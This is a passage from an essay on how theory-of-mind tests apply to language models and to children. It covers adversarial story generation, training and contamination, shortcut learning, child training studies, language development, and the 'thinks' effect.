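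StorySim's stories resemble the second row of the table. Bob and Alice meet in one room, Alice goes to another, and later she moves to a third without Bob's knowledge. Bob should think she is in the second room. When the models named a wrong room, they most often chose the one where the two had first met, as they would if they were using the shortcut "name the first place." A model could also make this mistake because it doesn't assume, as the stories do, that Bob sees where Alice goes when she leaves the first room.

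Getachew and Saparov later added newer models. On second-order questions about stories with 100 events, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4 were only nine percentage points apart. All the models did better on corresponding questions that didn't mention beliefs, such as where Alice went when the other two were in the room with her. But that wording helps, because it specifies which moment in the story to look for.

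The strongest models do better on new forms of question. One experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had models estimate the probability that a character would look in each container. In every condition, GPT-5 assigned about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was, and 0% to the one where it really was. GPT-4o assigned the believed location 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. People who know where an object really is tend to overestimate how likely others are to look there. GPT-5 showed no sign of this bias.

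*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a test closer to Lena's problem, in which the model has to plan and act to get someone else to believe something. The reported differences between scores imply that GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the false-belief tasks, people on 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 34%. Two older and smaller Claude models almost never succeeded. The unfamiliar form of question was therefore no obstacle for GPT-5, which stronger models have since replaced.

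### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

In the studies so far, the researchers wrote or generated items and then looked at the scores. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, instead used a model's mistakes to guide the writing. Their program, ExploreToM, looks for stories about which a particular model answers questions badly.

A language model first supplies a plausible setting, with characters, rooms, objects and containers. The plot comes from actions defined in a small artificial language. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object, change it (by salting an apple, for example), or tell others something in private or in public. A character may also watch an action in secret or miss it because of a distraction. After each action, a program updates its record of the real situation, what each character believes about it, and what they believe about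 one another's beliefs. The program uses this record to write questions and their correct answers, without help from a language model.

The program then has to choose among an enormous number of possible plots. It uses A* search, a standard method for finding a cheap route through a network. Each point in the network is an unfinished story, and each step adds three actions. The program puts its questions about the unfinished story to the target model and calculates a cost:

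cost = model's accuracy so far + 0.1 × share of sampled continuations that miss the user's requirements

The requirements might be three characters and four important actions, and the program samples 50 random continuations to see how many meet them. Suppose the model answers 60% of the questions about story A correctly, and 40 of the 50 continuations meet the requirements. Story A's score is then 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.62. For story B, the model's accuracy is 40% and only 10 continuations meet the requirements, so the score is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.48. Story B has the lower score because the model does worse on it, so the program extends it first. The program can evaluate 50 unfinished stories in each search.

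Sclar and colleagues ran the search with nine sets of actions, each with and without secret watchers and distractions. GPT-4o's lowest accuracy was 9%, on stories in which objects moved between containers and rooms. Llama-3.1-70B's lowest was 0%, on stories that combined moves between containers with secret watchers or distracted characters. Sahin and colleagues still cited these two figures in 2026, and nobody appears to have published ExploreToM scores for newer models.

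The figures are the worst results from 18 combinations, and GPT-4o's best was 77%. On a random sample of questions from all the stories that the program had built to defeat it, GPT-4o scored 61%. That score doesn't show how often it fails on new false-belief stories either, because the program had selected stories that GPT-4o did badly on. The selection seems to matter more than the search method. When Sclar and colleagues generated many stories and kept the hardest, Llama's accuracy was only two points higher than with A*.

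Many of the failures also had little to do with false beliefs. GPT-4o scored 58% on questions where the answer depended on which character the question was about, and 37% on questions where every character would have given the same answer. Keeping track of where characters and objects were seems to have been the greater problem. Hu and colleagues warn more generally that items researchers design to make a model fail may measure general reasoning more than theory of mind.

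### After publication

A program that can generate any number of test stories can also generate training data. Sclar and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 79,700 questions and answers from ExploreToM. The model's score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, the older collection of program-generated Sally-Anne stories, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, a successor to ToMi with longer chains of beliefs about beliefs. The model gained only six points on BigToM, whose stories are less like ExploreToM's, and its score stayed below 1% on the long conversations of FANToM.

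In *OSCToM*, Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues (2026) replaced the search with a generator that learns which plots to build, including lies and double bluffs. They trained the same small model on the generator's stories and report that it scored 76% on FANToM. The large difference from Sclar and colleagues' result may partly reflect how the two teams ran or scored the test. Sclar and colleagues attribute their model's failure to the length of the conversations, which can be more than three times as long as any story it was trained on.

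Ullman withheld a generator of altered stories to prevent language models from being trained on its output, but this also keeps other researchers from checking whether the published examples are typical. He compares testing language models to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth had to fill a leaking basin, because by the time someone has shown that one system lacks an ability, people are claiming that the next one has it.

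Ullman's article also shows why others need the exact text. An early version reported that GPT-3.5 made a mistake about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The mistake depended on an accidental double space before one sentence. With a single space, the model favored the right answer. If a researcher keeps all the items secret, nobody else can find such an error, or notice that a story like the one about Anna's tickets is ambiguous. An independent group could hold the items and run the test for everyone, but everyone would have to trust it. Secrecy also fails if the researcher sends the items to a company's chatbot and the company trains on them.

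Another option is to use each set of items once. Researchers keep the items private until they have tested every model they care about, then publish everything. Van Duijn's team did something like this with a test of beliefs about beliefs, based on an unpublished version of an existing test. Of the eleven models, only GPT-4 did well, and the materials are now online. Others can inspect such items and run them again on models with open weights, which don't change. They can't properly repeat the test on a closed model, because if an updated version scores higher, it may have improved or may have trained on the items. Models from different years are also hard to compare, because they will have taken different tests.

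Researchers can use StorySim or ExploreToM to generate new stories for each test, and because the programs are public, anyone can repeat an experiment with new stories of the same kind. The results will vary by chance. If a model's true success rate is 75%, its score on 100 stories will usually fall between 67% and 83%, so a replication needs several hundred stories to detect a modest change. A bigger problem is that the programs' rules are public too. A developer can train a model on a program's output, as Sclar and colleagues did, and the model may learn patterns that the program's stories share, even if it never trains on any story from the next test.

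For a closed model, the best choice seems to be items that are used once and then published, because others can at least check the items. A public generator is more useful for tracking progress over time, especially if its makers hold back some kinds of event for later tests. In ExploreToM, they would have to program by hand how each new kind of event changes each character's beliefs.

### Why people have to take the new items too

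Without human scores on both sets of stories, nobody can tell whether a model does worse on new stories because they are harder or for a reason that applies only to the model. Suppose a model's score falls from 95% on published stories to 75% on new ones. If people's scores fall from 95% to 93%, then 18 of the model's 20 lost points need an explanation that applies only to the model. If people's scores fall to 76%, only one point does, because the new stories are harder.

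People's scores vary between items that look alike. In Strachan's study, 92% of people gave the expected answer to a *faux pas* story about ugly curtains, but only 78% did so for one about an apple pie, and a referee agreed with the model's answer to the pie story. People also did slightly better on some of the new items than on the originals. They scored only 72% on BigToM's hardest questions and 55% on the planning test, which shows how much those tasks demand besides theory of mind.

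New test items need to be tried on people, even when the answer key has been checked. Sclar and colleagues found 99% agreement between a human reader and their program on 100 questions, which shows that the program's answers are right but not how well ordinary readers would do. In CogToM, human annotators decided which answers were correct, so the model scores measure agreement with those annotators. Getachew and Saparov did test people, but only 12 students, who averaged 96% on 50 stories each.

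People and models also have to be tested under the same conditions. Ivanova describes a grammar test on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 did badly. The people in the comparison had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback, while GPT-2 had received only the sentences. When another researcher gave a different model some examples first, that model did better than people.

Adults' scores can show whether a new item is fair, but to claim that a model performs like a six-year-old, researchers have to give the item to six-year-olds. Of the studies in this section, only van Duijn's tested children, and it required schools, tablets and consent for each of the 73. Every new set of stories would need the same effort, whereas decades of children's results already exist for the Sally and Anne story.

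## The assumption of no practice on this kind of test

A test-taker can practise a kind of question without seeing the question that later appears on the test. Someone who spends a month on number series before an aptitude test learns to start by subtracting neighbouring numbers, and will probably beat an equally able person who never practised. Practice leaves people with a habit of answering, especially if somebody says "right" or "wrong" after each attempt, whereas exposure to a test leaves them with an answer or an explanation to remember.

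So a new item that follows the old template doesn't restore the assumption of no practice. Changing the names and furniture prevents a model from reusing a remembered answer, but the habit it learned from stories like the one about Sally's marble works just as well on a story about Priya's scarf.

Preschoolers have little chance to form such a habit. A child usually hears at most a few false-belief stories, and experimenters don't normally tell her which answers were right. Some psychologists have deliberately given children practice on these tests to find out whether they could teach them to understand false beliefs.

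### Drilling children on Sally and Anne

In 1996 the psychologist John Swettenham gave autistic children repeated trials of the Sally-Anne story on a computer. *Thought-bubbles help children with autism acquire an alternative* (Wellman, Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 2002) describes the study. After a wrong answer, the program explained that Sally thinks the ball is in the blue box because she left it there, and asked the child to try again. Most of the children eventually solved the computer version and then a version with dolls, also called Sally and Anne, but they consistently failed several other tasks. Swettenham concluded that they had learned the task by rote, and suggested that they might have been choosing whichever container did not hold the ball.

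With two containers, that rule gives the right answer to every false-belief story on the template, but a single true-belief story would expose it.

Later experimenters tried to teach something closer to the idea of a belief. In one study they slotted photographs into a doll's head and told the children that people make a sort of picture in their heads when they look at something. Seven of the eight children then passed the Sally-Anne test when asked where Sally would look, but none could consistently say what she thought.

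Wellman, Baron-Cohen and their colleagues used cartoon thought-bubbles instead, with seven autistic boys and young men aged 8 to 18. In up to five half-hour sessions, the participants learned what a thought-bubble shows, then worked through cases where Sally could not see an object change or move. Before the lessons, 14% of their answers on the Sally-Anne test were correct. Afterwards, six of the seven passed a similar test acted out with two teddy bears, a bag and a box. Results on the Smarties task did not change, as the two who passed it had also passed before the lessons. A second study, with ten participants, found improvement on several other tasks.

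The article's title calls the method an alternative to a theory of mind, which seems too modest if the method works generally. Someone who imagines a bubble over the bear's head and fills it with what the bear last saw is tracking the bear's belief. The Smarties result suggests that these seven children had learned to do this for little besides moved objects.

### Lessons that differ from the test

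In *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind*, Slaughter and Gopnik (1996) worked with three-year-olds who had failed a false-belief test. Over two weeks, one group did tasks about belief and another did tasks about what people want and what they can see, both with feedback on their answers. A control group practised number conservation, the idea that spreading out a row of buttons doesn't change how many there are. The first two groups improved more on false-belief questions than the control group did, and a second experiment with a wider range of tests had the same result.

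The children who practised on desire and perception are more interesting, because nobody had taught them which answer to a belief question earns approval. Slaughter and Gopnik take the result as evidence that a child's ideas about the mind form a connected system, so that a lesson about one part helps with another. But if Fabricius is right, I think lessons about seeing could also teach children the rule that somebody who hasn't seen a thing will get it wrong, which would raise false-belief scores too.

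Other lessons were about language. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* summarises an experiment in which Hale and Tager-Flusberg taught some preschoolers complement clauses, as in "Anna said the cat was asleep", a sentence that can be true even if the cat was awake. Others learned relative clauses, as in "the cat that Anna fed". Only the children who practised complement clauses improved significantly on theory of mind.

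Lohmann and Tomasello (2003), in *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, gave three-year-olds three training sessions. Some children talked with the experimenter about deceptive objects, which look like something else. The talk shifted between the two views of each object but never used words such as "think". Other children heard sentences with complement clauses about ordinary objects. Both groups improved. A group that handled deceptive objects without any talk did not improve, so exposure to the kind of materials used in these tests was not enough.

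It is less clear what the grammar lessons taught. The question "What does Sally think is in the box?" contains a complement clause, so the lessons may simply have helped children follow it. In a later experiment, children improved after discussing or labelling objects, but not after practising complement clauses about ordinary objects.

A 2016 meta-analysis combined 45 controlled experiments covering 1,529 children, whose average age was just over five. Training raised scores by 0.75 standard deviations compared with the controls, which puts the average trained child above about 77% of untrained children. Longer sessions raised scores more. The difference was also larger when the control children had their own activity, so adult attention alone doesn't explain it.

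### How to tell whether a child has learned the concept

Psychologists look for *transfer*, improvement on tasks the training did not include. The teddy bears tested near transfer, because the materials changed but the plot did not. The Smarties task tested more distant transfer. Swettenham's pupils passed the test of near transfer but failed all the more distant ones, as we would expect if they had learned the test.

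The distance between the lessons and the test matters. *Training deaf college students to improve their theory of mind* points out that a test that repeats the content of the lessons can create an illusion of improvement. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a course in which deaf college students spent four sessions discussing what story characters had in mind. They improved on such stories and also on a more distant test, interpreting silent animations of geometrical shapes in terms of thoughts and intentions. A habit of answering learned from the stories seems unlikely to explain the improvement on the animations.

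Children can make broad gains too. In *Impact of Teacher's Mental State Talk on Young Children's Theory of Mind*, children whose teachers talked about mental states gained an average of 1.11 points on unexpected-transfer tasks and 0.46 on unexpected-contents tasks, while a control group gained 0.36 and 0.04. The control group's 0.36-point gain suggests that growing older or taking a test twice can raise scores by itself.

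Even when training improves a child's performance across many tasks, it doesn't show what the child lacked beforehand. Some psychologists hold that children have the concept of belief very early and fail the tests for other reasons, usually weak memory and self-control. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, concedes that this account doesn't easily explain why social experience and training affect the age of passing, and tries to repair it. If the concept is already there, training must remove some other obstacle, such as uncertainty about what the adult is asking. Whether or not the concept was there before training, a child who improves across many tasks now has a usable understanding of belief, but a child could improve on one story without it.

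### Giving a model practice

Developers can give a language model far more practice than any child gets, using the same two methods they use to turn it into an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on questions paired with the right answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes several answers to each question, and a program grades them.

The marking shows what such practice can and can't teach. Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, had models write eight attempts at each question. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, with half a point more or less for following the required format. In its standard form, the method then compares each attempt with the other seven:

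advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all eight attempts follow the format and two are right. The right ones score 2.5, the wrong ones −1.5, and the average is −0.5. The standard deviation is 1.73, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An attempt that reached "the drawer" by working out what Priya saw gets the same credit as one that named the first place. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't measure whether the written reasoning is correct, or whether the model used it.

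They asked the models to write a short if-then rule before answering, for example that Noor will make the latte from the pitcher if she thinks it holds oat milk. They trained several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 62% to 86% on ToMi, the program-generated Sally-Anne stories, and from 82% to 94% on BigToM, the set that includes Noor's latte. These gains are real, but for each test the model had practised on other questions from the same set.

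### What carries over

Three other groups tested trained models on kinds of question left out of their training. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) used ExploreToM along with FANToM, in which people join and leave long conversations, and Hi-ToM, which has chains of beliefs about beliefs. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared several training sets. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained on a mixture of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. All the scores below come from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after reinforcement learning.

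| Study | Practised on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam | FANToM, yes-no questions | New questions of the same type | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| Sarangi and Salam | FANToM, yes-no questions | FANToM, questions asking for a list | 43.0% | 40.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | New ExploreToM questions | 62.0% | 94.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 35.3% |
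| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | New OpenToM questions | 46.4% | 89.1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | ToMi | 54.7% | 74.0% |

The failure on list questions is the most telling. These questions concern the same sort of conversation as the yes-no questions, but ask the model to name everybody who knows a certain fact. A model that had learned to track who knows what should have improved on both formats. If a child could say whether Sally knows where the marble is, but was no better than before at saying which of the dolls know, we would not conclude that the lessons had worked.

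Sarangi and Salam found another odd result on Hi-ToM. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks the key is, and a fourth-order one asks where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks Dora thinks it is. Before training, the model answered 66% of first-order questions correctly and 34% of fourth-order ones. After practice on the first three orders, it scored 73% on first-order questions and 94% on fourth-order ones. It now did best on the questions that had been hardest, which it had never practised. Practice on fourth-order questions alone lowered its first-order score to 35%.

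Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason. In Hi-ToM, the right answer is nearly always where the object was when the outermost character in the question (here, Anna) left the scene. Answering by this rule, without considering Ben, Carl or Dora, gets 95% of all questions right and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones.

They then searched eight collections for such shortcuts. They had a language model propose simple rules, and counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also looked for giveaways in the wording. Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi failed these checks. Earlier studies had taken most of their practice material from these four collections, so it isn't surprising that models learned little from it besides shortcuts.

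The success of Lu and colleagues' model on ToMi looks less impressive because ToMi and Hi-ToM share a template of rooms, containers and people who come and go. Simple fine-tuning on the answers did even better, reaching 81% on ToMi, but it also brought scores on school mathematics problems close to zero, which suggests it did not improve reasoning in general. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, doubled its Hi-ToM score under reinforcement learning while its responses became 88% shorter, often containing little more than the answer.

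Larger models kept writing out their reasoning. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini one trained model's reasoning with the final sentence removed, GPT-4o-mini's fourth-order score rose from 31% to 77%. The reasoning therefore contained something useful, though it could also have helped if it only applied a shortcut well.

Zhong and colleagues' results with OpenToM, which had passed their search, are the best evidence that practice can teach a model something general. After reinforcement learning, the model gained nine points on ExploreToM and three on ToMATO, a set of conversations. After fine-tuning on the answers alone, it gained under two points on ExploreToM and lost almost eleven on ToMATO. Practice on first-order questions also raised the score on second-order ones from 46% to 74%. These gains are much smaller than the 43 points on OpenToM itself, so most of what the model learned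 seems specific to the practised material.

All of these are small models by current standards. A larger one might extract more from the same practice, or might need none.

### Training away

A model can get practice on false-belief tests even if no developer sets out to teach them, because adding published failures to the next round of training is enough. Hu and colleagues use the term *training away* for cases where those failures disappear but the model still solves the task in the same way. They also apply the term to worked examples in the prompt, which can improve answers without changing any of the model's weights.

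Ordinary contamination can make a new model look better than its predecessor, while training away failures can make a single product appear to improve from one month to the next without a change of name. New items don't solve this second problem, because each one can also be trained away after its first use.

Hu and colleagues compare the process to a multiplication lookup table that gains an entry after every mistake. Taken literally, the comparison understates what the models described above can do. A lookup table has no entry for a new problem, but Sarangi and Salam's model practised on about 900 FANToM questions and then got more than nine in ten new ones right. A table also couldn't cover all the possible stories. If sixteen different events can happen at each step, there are more than a trillion (16¹⁰) stories of ten events.

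The eleven times table is a closer comparison. A pupil drilled on problems up to 9 × 11 may learn to write the digit twice. This works for 7 × 11 even if the teacher left that problem out, but for 12 × 11 it gives 1212 instead of 132. Like the Hi-ToM shortcut, this is a rule rather than a list of memorized answers, and it fails just outside the range of the drill.

### When practice is wide enough

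One could object that any ability comes from practice on particular cases. If the teacher keeps adding problems on which the pupil's rule fails, the exceptions become harder to remember than ordinary multiplication, and the pupil may eventually switch to it. In the same way, perhaps a developer who trains away enough failures ends up with a model that understands false beliefs.

I think this is possible, but the number of items is weak evidence of whether it has happened. The pupil's rule would still give the right answers on ten thousand more problems below 10 × 11. The number of *kinds* of problem in the practice should matter more, as should whether each shortcut fails on at least some of them. To check this, researchers can leave one kind out of the training, add the others one by one, and see whether the score on the missing kind rises.

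Sarangi and Salam's experiment comes close to this, since they trained a model on every combination of their three practice sets but never on OpenToM. The model scored 59.2% on OpenToM before training. It averaged 59.9% after training on one set, 60.0% after two, and 59.4% after all three. Training on a set led to high scores on that set but almost no improvement on OpenToM. We would expect the same from Hu and colleagues' table if its entries were kinds of question instead of single questions. But all three practice sets contained shortcuts, so we can't tell from this experiment what training on sets without shortcuts would have done.

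If a model did well on each new kind of test at the first attempt, its earlier practice would no longer be a reason to doubt that it understands belief. Slaughter and Gopnik taught children about belief, and nobody counts that teaching against the children's understanding. GPT-5's success on the planning test, where it had to act to change what somebody believed, is some evidence of this kind. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had said which kinds of theory-of-mind question the model had practised. Rivière and colleagues saw that general training as an assistant can also raise false-belief scores, in their case OLMo 2's, so a model may have had relevant practice even if its developer never mentions any. A developer could remove much of the doubt by choosing one kind of question in advance, keeping it out of all stages of training, and letting other people write the test.

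## The assumption of limited language

Children take false-belief tests while they are still learning to talk. A child may understand that Sally is mistaken but fail because she can't follow the question. But if she passes, her answer is more convincing than an adult's would be, because she has heard too little language to guess how stories about hidden marbles usually continue.

### When the wording hides the ability

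The question "Where does Sally think her marble is?" is harder than it looks to an adult, because it has one clause inside another and the inner clause is about something untrue. Children with specific language impairment have language skills well behind their age without an obvious cause such as deafness. *Theory of Mind Deficits and Social Emotional Functioning in Preschoolers* cites several studies in which young children with this condition could pass false-belief tests in simple wording but had trouble when the wording was more complex. Sally's belief is false in either wording, so the complex wording probably hid an ability that these children had.

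Aalborg University's *Children with language impairment have more difficulties understanding Theory of Mind* summarises a meta-analysis of 17 studies with 745 children aged 4 to 12. Children with a language impairment scored 0.98 standard deviations lower on theory-of-mind tests than other children their age, which puts the average child with an impairment below about 84% of the others. This figure doesn't show how many of them misunderstood the questions and how many were slower to develop the ability.

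To separate these possibilities, psychologists design tests with very few words. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, used one with a picture of a boy fishing, his rod bending and an empty thought bubble over his head. The child lifts a flap at the end of the line and finds a boot, which the boy can't see. She then chooses a fish, a boot or a bird to put in the bubble, and the right choice is the fish.

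Tests for infants don't involve questions. *False belief understanding in deaf children* describes one in which 15-month-olds saw somebody reach for a watermelon in one of two boxes. The watermelon then moved to the other box, and the person either saw this or didn't. The experimenters concluded from where the infants looked that they expected the person to reach for the box where she believed the watermelon was. If they are right, children understand false beliefs long before they can talk about them, and the usual tests badly underestimate two- and three-year-olds. But de Villiers and de Villiers report that many laboratories have failed to replicate such findings. The infants may also be using a simpler rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them.

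### Language and passing

Preschoolers with better language do better on false-belief tests. Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ann Dack combined the available studies in a 2007 meta-analysis. As de Villiers and de Villiers summarise it, the words a child understands accounted for 12% of the variation in false-belief scores, general language ability for 27% and grammar for 29%. Memory for complement clauses, which some of the training experiments described above taught, had the strongest link, at 44% (a correlation of 0.66), but fewer studies had measured it.

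One test of complement clauses shows why they might matter. The experimenter tells the child, "The woman said she found her slipper. But look, it was really a mouse." The experimenter then asks what the woman said she found. Four-year-olds answer "slipper", but three-year-olds consistently answer "mouse", although they have just heard the right answer and don't need to work out what the woman was thinking. Their mistake is very like the one they make about Sally, since in both cases they report the facts when the question depends on what someone said or believed. They may not yet be able to handle a sentence that is true as a whole but contains a false claim, or they may just find it hard to hold back what they know is true. Some psychologists suspect that the test really measures the second difficulty.

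The correlation could also arise because children learn to use such sentences once they understand false beliefs. Jill de Villiers and a colleague expected this when they tested 28 preschoolers four times over a year, but found that the children mastered the sentences first and then began to pass false-belief tests. The 2025 study followed 258 children aged three to five, most of them from low-income families in Texas and Florida, over a school year. At the beginning, vocabulary, complement clauses and the ability to hold back a tempting answer all contributed to false-belief scores. By the end, complement clauses had the largest direct effect.

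Mastery of complement clauses may still be mainly a sign of good language in general. A later meta-analysis found 18 studies that had measured both, and in 10 of them general language predicted false-belief performance better. Six of those 10 studied speakers of Cantonese or Korean, in which the verb itself can show whether a belief is true or false, so children who speak these languages may need complement clauses less.

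### Deaf children who learn to sign late

Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and these children get little language of any kind in their first years. Many of them have no other condition that would affect how they understand people. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal ran the first study of their false-belief understanding, with deaf children aged 8 to 13 whose non-verbal intelligence was in the typical range. Only 35% passed both versions of the test, according to *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*. Two of the children had deaf parents who signed, and both did well. Later studies confirmed the difference. *Emotion recognition and false belief in deaf or hard-of-hearing preschool children* reports that children who sign from birth do about as well as hearing children, while results for children with cochlear implants are mixed.

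De Villiers and de Villiers found that deaf children with delayed language were behind on false-belief tests even when the tests needed very few words, so late signers don't fail only because they misunderstand the question. The same children matched hearing children on memory and self-control, and on games in which they had to deceive somebody.

The most extreme cases come from Nicaragua, where deaf pupils at special schools began to create a new sign language around 1980. The first signers had few grammatical ways to express what someone thinks, and later pupils added more. Signers who lacked these forms failed a non-verbal false-belief test even as adults, while those who had them passed, so some younger signers did better than older ones. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* studied deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never joined a signing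 community and used home-made gestures with the hearing people around them. Watching people interact all their lives had not been enough for these adults to develop an understanding of false belief.

Psychologists disagree about what language does for these children. De Villiers and de Villiers think that children need language to develop reasoning about false beliefs. *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* argues that children have the concept of belief very early and that social experience helps them use it. It cites a finding that deaf 23-month-olds with hearing parents failed a test that asks no direct question, while hearing children of the same age passed, but this finding fits either view.

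A child's limited language is one reason to trust her answer, even though language helps children pass false-belief tests. The help described here is help with thinking about other people. A learner could also pick up something much simpler from language, which is the pattern of which words tend to follow which others in stories of this kind. That would require no idea of belief, but a preschooler is unlikely to have experienced enough language to learn it.

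### The reversal in language models

Language models are best at language. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compared how soon the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned grammar and false-belief stories. Within its first 25 billion tokens of training, the model scored above 80% on a test covering 67 points of English grammar and meaning. It took at least 300 billion tokens to score consistently above chance on the false-belief stories. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need more than 20,000 years to hear that much language.

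A child who fails a false-belief test may simply not have understood the question, but a pass is fairly good evidence that she understands false beliefs. A language model's pass is harder to interpret, because the right answer may come from patterns among words that no child could have picked up. Its failure on a plainly written story is more informative, since difficult grammar is unlikely to be the cause.

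Wording still makes some difference to models. Trott and colleagues asked 21 models trained as assistants to complete an unfinished sentence about a character, then gave them the same stories as a question from a user. The average score rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve.

### How far word statistics go

Because a language model learns mainly by predicting words, researchers can also use it to study how much of human behavior word statistics could explain. If a model trained on text gives the same answers as people, word statistics are in principle enough to produce those answers. If people do something the model doesn't, they may be drawing on something besides word statistics.

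In an experiment published in *Cognitive Science* in 2023, Trott and colleagues gave 613 adults one new story each and used a version of GPT-3 in this way. GPT-3's answers depended on what the character knew, but less than people's did, and its word probabilities did not fully account for how people answered. The experiment used only that model, which OpenAI has since retired. The 2026 study repeated the comparison with its 41 open models.

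In one story, David and Marta bring home some wine. David puts it in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. In the false-belief version, he goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is away. In the true-belief version, he watches her move it before he goes out. The passage ends either with a belief, "David thinks the wine is in the", or with an action, such as "David goes to get the wine from the". Each passage mentions the garage and the fridge twice, and the versions vary which comes first and which comes last, so a model gains nothing by always naming the first or the last place mentioned. These variations give 16 versions of each of the 12 stories, or 192 passages.

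For each passage, the researchers calculated

log odds = ln *p*(original place) − ln *p*(new place)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a word as the continuation. Suppose a model gives "garage" 30% and "fridge" 10% when David missed the move. The log odds are ln 3, or 1.10, and the model has the right answer. When David saw the move, suppose it gives "garage" 24% and "fridge" 16%. The log odds fall to 0.41, so the model has responded to what David knows, but it still prefers the garage, which is now wrong. A model can therefore be *sensitive* to a character's knowledge and have poor accuracy.

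Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive, and the best of them, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Trott and colleagues also ran seven larger open models through an online service, including versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive and scored between 57.8% and 73.4%.

To find out whether word statistics could account for people's answers, the researchers predicted each person's answer from a model's log odds, the verb and the order in which the places were mentioned. They then added whether the character had seen the move. This improved the prediction a great deal for every model, but it should have made little difference if people had relied only on patterns that the model had also learned. The best model's log odds accounted for only 26% of the variation in people's answers from one passage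 to another.

Trott and colleagues did not test the closed commercial models that are now the strongest, such as the GPT-5 models described earlier, and they acknowledge that these would plausibly score higher. But a leading chatbot would be poorly suited to this purpose, because outsiders don't know what went into its training. Scores also rose with model size, so the gap between people and the open models is not a fixed limit on what word statistics can achieve, and a larger model trained on only ordinary text might close it.

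### The "thinks" effect

The wording of the last sentence affected the models' answers more than it should have. When it said that David "thinks" the wine is somewhere, models leaned towards the garage, where the wine no longer was. When it described an action, they leaned more towards the fridge. They did this whether or not David had seen the move, so the word "thinks" helped them on false-belief passages and hurt them on true-belief ones.

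Trott and colleagues found the same tendency in people when they reanalyzed the answers of the 613 adults. The word "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the original place by about 2.8, which raises a 50% chance to about 73%.

A likely explanation is how people use the verb. If you know that Bo went to the shop, and Alex knows it too, you will normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the shop". If you say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the shop", your listener will suspect that you aren't sure or that Alex is wrong. Linguists call this an anti-presupposition. Someone who has heard thousands of such sentences, or a model trained on them, will connect "thinks" with mistakes.

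The size of the "thinks" effect in people falls almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models, but what the character saw affects people more than it affects any of the models. Word statistics are therefore enough to explain how people respond to the verb, but in these models they don't explain how people respond to the character's knowledge.

Young children may be less open to this influence. Wellman and colleagues found that it made no detectable difference whether experimenters asked children where Maxi would look or what he would think. Perhaps preschoolers have not heard enough sentences with "thinks" for the word to influence their answers. If so, their limited language protects the test from a distortion that affects both adults and models.

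### The effect in OLMo 2

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 17 models and found the same pattern. They had first checked that the passages were not in OLMo 2's training data, though it may contain many stories built on the same template. The table gives the percentage of right answers for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main stage of training. Each figure comes from 48 passages.

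| Story and last sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model usually named the garage, where the wine had been originally, whether or not David had seen Marta move it. It therefore got 45 of 48 answers right when David hadn't seen the move, but only 9 of 48 when he had. Somebody who tested it only on the false-belief stories might conclude that it understood false beliefs very well.

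The 7-billion-parameter model made the opposite mistake when the story ended with an action. It answered correctly in every true-belief story but in only 2 of the 48 false-belief ones, as a three-year-old who reports the facts would. So the same model can look like a younger or an older child depending on the story's last sentence.

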